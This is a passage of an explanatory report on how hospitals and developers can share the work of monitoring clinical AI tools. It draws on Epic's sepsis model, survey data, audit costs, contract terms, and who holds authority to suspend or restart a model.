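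Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before it uses the model. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, which could explain part of the gap. The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input probably contributed too. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of the model's apparent accuracy may have come from the doctor's judgment.

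*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of those alerts may have been right, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The alerts were enough of a nuisance at Michigan that the committee in charge of clinical AI switched the model off in April 2020 (Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

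Nobody had changed the model, so this is strong evidence against MDMA's suggestion that locked models may need no monitoring. It also counts against leaving monitoring to developers alone, because the hospitals, not the developers, had the alerts, the patients and the power to stop using the model.

But Michigan is a poor guide to what other hospitals could have done. It had researchers who knew how to test a model, and they had a reason to look for errors because they could publish the result. Most hospitals lack that reason, and those without such a team had only Epic's figures.

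Epic overhauled the model in 2022, making it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024 Epic released seismometer, free software that helps hospitals check a model's accuracy on local data. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, which suggests that the model improved, although the first version was tested at different hospitals and with a different definition of sepsis.

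The changes also moved work to the deployer. A hospital that tunes the model has to choose the data, test the result and decide when to tune it again.

### How many hospitals check their models?

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, most of which came from the maker of their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias.

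The federal health-IT office reported higher figures for the following year in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025). By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated it in some way after it went into use.

These results cast doubt on the claim that hospitals cannot monitor their AI. But the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and the two analyses may have counted a "yes" differently. A hospital that checked one model once could truthfully report that it evaluates its AI. The figures don't show how many hospitals could have stated a model's sensitivity for the previous week, or would have noticed if it had fallen.

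The averages also hide the hospitals the American Hospital Association is most worried about. In 2024, 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Independent hospitals may be waiting because they can't check the tools, or because they can't afford them.

### What does monitoring cost?

Few hospitals have published what they spend. One of the best figures comes from *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu and colleagues, 2022), which reports that auditing two models at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. The models predict which patients may soon die, so that doctors can talk to them about their wishes.

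That is about 58 hours per model. At that rate, a health system that audited 40 models once a year would need 2,300 hours, or more than one full-time post. A rural hospital with three models would need about a month of one person's time. Later audits should be quicker, because the team can reuse its code. The delay is a bigger problem, since a developer could release a new version before an eight-month audit of the old one ended.

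Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of the radiology company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, thinks that even private practices can monitor imaging tools. *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) describes her method. A language model extracts the findings from every radiologist's report and compares them with the imaging tool's result. A radiologist then reviews some of the cases where the two agree and some where they disagree, and the practice extrapolates from those cases to the rest.

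Suppose a practice has 10,000 scans, with 9,700 agreements and 300 disagreements, and a radiologist reviews 100 of each. The AI was wrong in 60 of the disagreements, which scales up to 180 errors, and in one of the agreements, which scales up to 97, for an estimated total of 277. The estimate would have been 180 if she had found no errors among the agreements, and 374 if she had found two. So the practice should spend most of its review time on the agreements. At five minutes a scan, 200 reviews take about 17 hours.

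Kottler's company has a stake in the answer, and a practice still needs someone to set up the comparison. Hospitals could share that work. If each of the 95 organisations using Epic's second sepsis model spent 58 hours a year on a separate audit, together they would spend over 5,500 hours a year, much of it writing nearly identical code.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025 it published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, technology companies and others. The guidance's seven elements cover governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

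The two bodies advise hospitals to ask, before buying a tool, how the developer tested it and whether the developer will help test it on local patients. The hospital should then monitor the tool in proportion to its risk, most closely if it informs or drives clinical decisions, and report problems to the developer.

This guidance puts more of the work on hospitals than their own association wanted. It is voluntary, but it has some force because it comes from an accreditor, and hospitals may expect it to become a requirement. It is also general, so a hospital that follows it will have a committee and a policy but must still decide who reads the sepsis chart.

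### Dividing the work

The table assigns each task to one accountable party, which must answer for it if it isn't done. The other party must help. The assignments depend on who holds the evidence and who can act on it.

| Task | Accountable | Must help | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emit the log | Developer | Deployer | Connects the tool to its records and checks that entries arrive |
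| Store the log | Deployer | Developer | Exports everything held on its own servers |
| Label errors | Deployer | Developer | Explains how it defined the outcome when it built the model |
| Watch for drift at one hospital | Deployer | Developer | Supplies the charts and suggested alarm levels |
| Watch for drift across hospitals | Developer | Deployer | Sends counts of outputs, errors and outcomes |
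| Announce updates | Developer | Deployer | Runs its own test cases and tells staff |
| Investigate an error | Deployer | Developer | Reruns the case and reports what the model did |
| Suspend the model | Deployer | Developer | Provides an off switch and warns of faults found elsewhere |
| Restart it | Deployer | Developer | Shows that the correction works |
| Tell patients | Deployer | Developer | Explains the fault and which outputs it affected |

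The hospital is accountable for seven of the ten tasks, which the hospital association would probably resist. Most of those seven require authority over a ward or access to a patient's later diagnosis, and a developer has neither. The hospital can still pay the developer, a larger hospital or a registry to do much of the work, but it should make the decisions itself and keep a copy of the log that it can search without asking permission.

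The developers' duties come first in practice, because the hospital can't do any of its own tasks properly if the software doesn't record the silent scores. A hospital that bought a tool without a log and then found that it couldn't label errors would have a fair complaint against both the developer and whoever signed the contract.

When a hospital builds its own model, as Duke's innovation institute did, the same organisation appears in both columns. The hospital should then give the two roles to different teams, so that the people who built the alert don't also decide whether it has failed.

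### Who can switch a model off?

A named role that somebody fills at all hours, such as the senior doctor on duty, should have the authority to suspend a model. A committee that meets monthly is too slow to stop an insulin assistant that has begun to double doses. The duty doctor can stop the tool immediately, even at night, and explain the decision to the committee later.

The hospital can agree in advance on what justifies suspending the tool. It might suspend a deterioration alert at once if scores stop arriving, if the version number changes without notice, or if two patients collapse in the same week after low scores that seem to have the same cause. An alarm on an accuracy chart would instead lead to an investigation within two working days, since the fall in accuracy could be due to chance or to successful treatment.

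Suspending the alert can also do harm. If a fault affects only patients with old blood tests, switching off the whole alert would take away useful warnings from everyone else. The hospital could instead suppress the score for the affected patients and have nurses check them by hand. Nurses need to know as soon as the score disappears, because they could easily mistake a blank space on the chart for a sign that the patient is well.

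Restarting a model requires evidence that the fault is gone. One way to get it is to run the corrected model silently, so that it produces scores but sends no pages. Duke uses a similar silent stage before its models reach clinicians, according to Bedoya and colleagues (2022), who describe the health system's framework for overseeing its prediction models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when such "shadow-mode" tests count as reliable evidence.

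Measuring a model's accuracy through silent running takes a long time. A hospital with ten deteriorating patients a week would have 50 cases after five weeks. If the model flagged 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 46% to 74%. If the hospital has kept a year of inputs, the developer can rerun the corrected model on about 520 past cases. The interval would then narrow to between 56% and 64% if it flagged the same share. A few days of silent running can then confirm that live data reach the model correctly.

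### Terms to put in the contract

Hospitals have to get much of the developer's help through contracts, especially if the health department drops the model-information rules for record software, as it has proposed. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices, objected to that proposal, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

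**Data access.** The contract should give the hospital every log entry, including scores that led to no alert, in a form that other software can read. It should set a deadline, such as two working days, for the developer to release internal artifacts after an incident. In return, the hospital should promise to send monthly counts of errors and outcomes, which the developer needs to compare sites. Both parties should be free to publish what they find about the model's accuracy. Michigan's results would have done little to help other hospitals if a contract had kept them private.

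**Update notices.** Thirty days' notice of a planned change would give the hospital time to run its test cases. For an urgent safety fix, the developer could install the change first and explain it the same day. The duty to give notice must also cover changes by the company that supplies an underlying language model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering controls on such changes that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality files to authorisation in advance. If the FDA chose the note, only a contract requiring the developer to report the change would ensure that the hospital learned of it.

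**Indemnity** is a promise by one party to cover another's losses from a legal claim. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, advise hospitals to bargain for it, and for the information they need to monitor the tool. It would be fair for the developer to cover losses from faults in the model, and for the hospital to cover losses from its own settings and its failure to follow instructions. The event log would then help to determine who pays.

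An indemnity can be worth much less than it appears. If a tool costs $60,000 a year, the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and a claim costs $2 million, the developer pays 3% of the claim. A young company may also lack the money to pay, so the hospital should ask for proof of insurance.

The hospital should be able to stop using the tool on safety grounds without paying a penalty, and to stop paying for it if the developer can't correct the fault within an agreed time. Otherwise, the financial loss would give the person with authority to switch it off a reason to delay.

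A large health system can negotiate all of these terms. Small hospitals usually get the standard contract, so they would do better to buy through a purchasing group that bargains for many hospitals at once.

### The silent alert, with the tasks assigned

Suppose the hospital treating the woman with pneumonia has made these arrangements. The developer's software writes an entry for 02:00 and the hospital stores it. On Wednesday morning the safety team finds the score of 38, sees that her blood tests were nearly 21 hours old, and provisionally labels the output a miss.

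The team searches the log for other patients with low scores and tests more than 12 hours old. It finds 14, and nurses examine all of them before lunch. The duty doctor suspends the score for anyone with tests that old and leaves it running for the rest. None of this requires the developer's agreement.

The developer then has two working days to rerun the case. It confirms that the age of the tests lowered the score, and checks its data from other customers for patients who collapsed after a low score based on old tests. If it finds more, it warns every hospital that uses the model. The developer also proposes a new version that gives no score when the tests are too old. The hospital reruns that version on its stored cases, runs it silently for a few days, and then restarts the full alert.

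A doctor tells the woman's family that a warning system had scored her as low risk, that the score relied on old tests, and that the hospital has changed how it uses the system. The doctor should also say that nobody knows whether an earlier warning would have kept her off the ventilator.

If the six-hour mute had blocked the page instead, most of the people involved would have done the same things, but the hospital would have had to correct its own rule. The table assigns the investigation before anyone knows who was at fault, so the two parties can't delay it by arguing over blame.

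### A hospital with 20 patients

A small rural hospital might have 20 inpatients and about one unexpected collapse a week. It could easily store the 1,920 log entries that one deterioration model would create each day, but it has no data analyst and too few patients for reliable statistics.

If the alert's sensitivity fell from 60% to 45%, the number of missed patients would rise from about 21 a year to 29. The hospital would need most of a year to tell that rise from chance. If 40 similar hospitals using the same version pooled their counts, the misses would rise from about 69 a month to 95, and an analyst could see the change within a month or so. The developer, a regional network or a registry could track the pooled counts. Each hospital would have to send in its numbers, which its software could do automatically.

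Pooling won't reveal a fault in this hospital's own laboratory link, so the hospital needs a few checks that don't depend on large samples. Software can alert the charge nurse when scores stop arriving or when a patient's blood tests are more than 12 hours old. A doctor or senior nurse can also review the log after every collapse. At 15 minutes each, 52 reviews take 13 hours a year, far less than a formal audit. These reviews would probably have caught the fault that silenced the alert for the woman with pneumonia.

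The charge nurse also needs the authority to switch the alert off at night, and a paper scoring chart to use until it is back on. If the hospital can't arrange even this much, it has good reason to wait before buying the alert, provided its nurses already have a reliable way to notice patients who are getting worse.
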